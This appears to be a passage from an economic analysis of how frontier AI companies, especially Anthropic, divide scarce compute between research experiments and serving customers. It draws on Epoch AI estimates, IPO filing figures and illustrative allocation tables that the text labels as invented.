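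The shortage was also partly Anthropic's own choice. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company was spending somewhat less on compute than some rivals, and he had earlier accused unnamed competitors of taking too much risk. The newsletter writer taekim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic will probably suffer for having underestimated demand. A company can correct such a mistake by ordering more chips, unless the whole industry is short of them.

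### Whether the whole industry is running short

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens that the world's newest chips could produce with the number customers might want. To estimate supply, it assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 serve Kimi K2.6, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. Those chips account for about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

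Whether customer demand would crowd out experiments depends heavily on the length of each request. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. Requests processed together can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own record, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to match 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, a length that long coding sessions can reach.

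Epoch AI estimated demand by applying reported AI use among staff at Apple and Meta to the roughly 14 million software developers who use AI every day. This gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expects supply for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, demand would gain on supply by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up.

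| Length of request, tokens | Supply, tokens per second | If demand starts at 4 billion | If demand starts at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Already short | 10 months |

The range is wide, and the growth rates don't measure quite the same thing. The supply figure is for one large model, while Google's tokens come from models of many sizes. Some of the tenfold growth may reflect a move to small models that cost less to run. Falling prices also encouraged use. Epoch AI notes that in early 2026 the chips could still have handled all the tokens that providers worldwide were processing, unless the requests were very long. The calculation leaves out 60% of the world's computing power, but it assigns every chip it counts to customers and none to research.

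The supply of computing capacity for the long requests that coding agents make has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its *AI scaling* (2026) reported in November that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, although the chips' total processing speed grew only 2.6-fold. If demand kept growing tenfold a year, it would still double relative to supply annually.

Rental prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting a chip fell between 2023 and 2025, then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause, because both were buying so much compute. Long contracts protect the two companies from part of this increase, but universities and small developers that rent by the month pay all of it. Customer demand may therefore first crowd out experiments by researchers outside the frontier companies.

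### When to move a chip from research to customers

A company that wants to earn as much as possible over time should move chips to customers until the profit from one more chip-hour of serving equals the expected value of the research it would give up. If S is the number of chips serving customers, R the number in research and C the fixed total, the rule is

profit from the last serving chip-hour = expected value of the last research chip-hour, with S + R = C

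The value of the last chip-hour in each use falls as the company assigns more chips to that use, because it serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first. Suppose S chips serve customers and R chips do research. The last serving chip-hour earns $120,000 divided by S, before rent, and the last research chip-hour is worth $240,000 divided by R. With 100,000 chips in total, both values are $3.60 when a third of the chips serve customers. These numbers are invented to illustrate what happens when demand doubles.

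| Situation | Chips serving customers | Chips in research | Value of the last chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33,000 | 67,000 | $3.60 |
| Demand doubles, no more chips available | 50,000 | 50,000 | $4.80 |
| Demand doubles, more chips for rent at $3.60 | 67,000 | 67,000 | $3.60 |
| Demand doubles, all chips cost 30% more | 51,000 | 51,000 | $4.68 |
| Demand and the value of research both double, no more chips | 33,000 | 67,000 | $7.20 |

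If the company can rent as many chips as it likes at the old price, customers don't reduce the compute available for research, because the company rents another 33,000 chips to serve them. Customer demand crowds out experiments only when the company can't get more chips or when chip prices rise. In the example, a 30% price increase cuts research compute by 23%, almost as much as if the company could get no extra chips.

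The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the value of an experiment in advance. Research on reducing the compute needed for serving is the easiest to judge, since the compute it uses and the compute it saves are both measured in chip-hours. Suppose a project takes 10 million chip-hours and has a one-in-twenty chance of reducing the compute for serving by 20%. At a company that uses 2 billion chip-hours a year to serve customers, success would free 400 million a year, so the expected saving in the first year is 20 million chip-hours, twice what the project used. A shortage of chips is no reason to cancel such a project, however much customers will pay, unless the company can't wait for the result.

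Anthropic's recent releases suggest that gains of this size are possible. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Anthropic attributed the reduction to a lower price and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. If the compute used per task also fell by 40%, the same chips could do 67% more tasks.

### How automated research could change the balance

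Automated research would make a chip-hour of experiments more valuable if it supplied more good ideas than the company could test. In the formula Tadepalli uses, multiplying research labour by ten makes an extra chip for experiments 3.5 times as valuable. If customer demand only doubled in the same time, the rule would move chips from customers to research. The value of an extra experiment chip would rise less if AI labour could replace experiments.

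Rijo quotes a new passage in the amended filing in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, concludes that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believed this would give up a lot of current revenue to protect its research, though Anthropic also has a reason to make its future sound exciting in a prospectus.

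Anthropic's code output has already grown faster than its compute. Its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Quarterly compute spending grew about 16-fold over the same period. Much of the extra code may be of little use to research, but if even a modest part of it sets up experiments, Anthropic has more experiments waiting for each chip than it used to.

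Better AI also raises what customers will pay. A model that can do a researcher's work can do much other skilled work, so each chip that runs it for customers could earn more. Automated research therefore raises the value of a chip both in experiments and in serving customers, and the division of compute depends on which value grows faster. A company could avoid some of the pressure to serve customers by keeping its best model for its own staff, but its rivals might then sell a comparable one.

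### What a company loses by cutting research

Anthropic increased R&D's share of its compute while customers were waiting, even though revenue per dollar of serving costs rose sixfold. If Anthropic could have moved the chips freely, it must have expected its last dollar of research compute to be worth more than customers would have paid to use that compute. Some of the increase may have been less deliberate, since Anthropic ordered the capacity long before it knew the demand and can't switch every chip between research and serving customers.

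The main reason to protect research is that customers can leave. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. thezvi blames the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, had risen tenfold since early August. It adds that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were pushing their staff to use internal alternatives, and that many companies had begun to limit their spending on AI. These causes are hard to separate, and limited capacity may also have held revenue back. But at the third quarter's level, losing 10% of sales would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion a quarter, so research can be worth its chips even if it prevents only a small share of customers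 from leaving.

Revenue also helps a company buy more chips for both uses. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to CNN Chile. Its share sale in November raised about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums would cover the compute commitments due in the following twelve months three times over.

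Lenders are also willing to finance Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes an arrangement in which large investors lend to a separate entity that owns the computing equipment, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the loan. Broadcom has to step in only if Anthropic stops paying. A lack of money therefore seems unlikely to force Anthropic to choose between research and customers soon, though the supply of chips still limits how much compute it can buy.

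Public shareholders could still press for more compute to go to serving customers. A shareholder who plans to sell within a year gains more from this year's profits than from a model due in two years. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects the share of Anthropic's compute that earns revenue to rise as demand for frontier training stabilises, although the serving share fell over the previous year.

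Shareholders would have trouble forcing such a change. Mint reports that Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that any four of them can decide how to use it. On the day trading began, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He made no promise about research compute. A falling share price could still influence the founders, because Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and may want to sell more shares. OpenAI had no public shareholders, and Sam Altman had ruled out a share sale in 2026.

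### A smaller share of a larger total

R&D compute can grow even if its share of total compute falls. The change in R&D compute is the new share divided by the old one, multiplied by the growth in total compute. The table starts from Anthropic's 66% share and supposes it drops to 35%. These scenarios are illustrations, and Anthropic has not announced such a plan.

| Growth in total compute | R&D compute if its share stays at 66% | R&D compute if its share falls to 35% |
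|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times as much | 0.8 times as much |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times as much | The same |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| 4 times | 4 times as much | 2.1 times as much |

If experiments keep the same share of R&D compute, the compute they get rises when total compute quadruples, falls when total compute grows by half, and stays level when total compute reaches about 1.9 times its starting amount. In every row, however, R&D has 47% less compute than it would have had at the old share, so if customer demand caused the change, it crowded out research even in the last row. The lost growth matters if useful experiments have to get bigger along with the largest models. When full-sized training runs also quadruple in size, 2.1 times as much R&D compute is enough for only about half as many experiments near that size.

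The calculation should use chip-hours instead of spending, because spending overstates the growth in compute when prices rise. If a chip-hour becomes 30% more expensive, total spending has to grow about 2.5 times, instead of 1.9 times, to leave research with the same number of chip-hours.

### What the companies project

Both companies expect to grow faster than the break-even rate, at least for the next year. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If this means 12 GW by the end of 2027, power would grow 2.5-fold each year, and computing capacity somewhat faster. These projections are for OpenAI's total compute and do not separate research from customer use.

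Anthropic's contracts allow a firmer projection. Its commitments for compute and infrastructure in the twelve months after September 2026 total $69.8 billion, 3.2 times the roughly $21.8 billion it spent on compute in the previous twelve months. At constant prices, R&D's share of compute would have to fall from 66% to below about 21% before the amount of R&D compute shrank. If a chip-hour cost 30% more, that threshold would be about 27%. The comparison is rough because lease payments may not match the expense Anthropic reports for the same period. It also leaves out any capacity Anthropic adds at short notice.

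Anthropic expects to need a lot of compute beyond that. According to Mint, it had signed commitments of $900.9 billion by November, with about half due by the end of 2030. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Like OpenAI's forecasts, these figures show how much compute the company plans to pay for, but not how much of it researchers will get.

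### Where the danger would be greatest

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. They could not sustain that growth for as long if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew as quickly.

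Once the frontier companies hold most of the world's chips, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's total. That limit would not by itself reduce the compute available for experiments. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the companies' compute grew at that rate for a year while R&D's share fell from 66% to 35%, R&D would still get 1.3 times as much compute as the year before.

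The danger becomes much greater if spending on chips also stops growing. Suppose the world's computing capacity has been growing 2.5 times a year, spending then stays flat, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, about the historical rate. If owners retire no old chips, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.8 in the first year and 1.6 in the second, both below the break-even rate of 1.9. Companies that already held most of the chips would then have to take compute from research to expand service to customers quickly.

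Flat spending is a real possibility. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have no room left to expand, continued fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

The reason for a slowdown would matter as much as its size. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes one natural starting assumption, that frontier companies' revenue growth will slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50% and less, as their products mature and most potential customers have adopted them. If chip purchases slow because customers want less, customers will also compete less with researchers for the chips a company already has. Anthropic has to pay for most of its contracted capacity whether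 or not customers use it, so researchers could use the remainder.

That would last only as long as Anthropic could pay. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $67.8 billion, slightly less than the commitments due over the following twelve months. Understanding AI warns that Anthropic could struggle to meet its later commitments if demand for its products is close to saturation. Its cash gives it several years to adjust, but after that it would probably have to cut research along with everything else.

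A price war would reduce the profit from each chip-hour of serving, which under the decision rule is a reason to move chips to research. But it would also reduce the money available to pay for that research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $10.7 billion left after the costs of serving, sales, marketing and partners. If it had charged half as much for the same work, and those sales, marketing and partner costs had also halved, it would have had about $4.2 billion left. Its R&D compute alone cost at least $5.9 billion. Investors would have had to pay the difference, whereas Google and Meta could have covered such a gap with their advertising profits.
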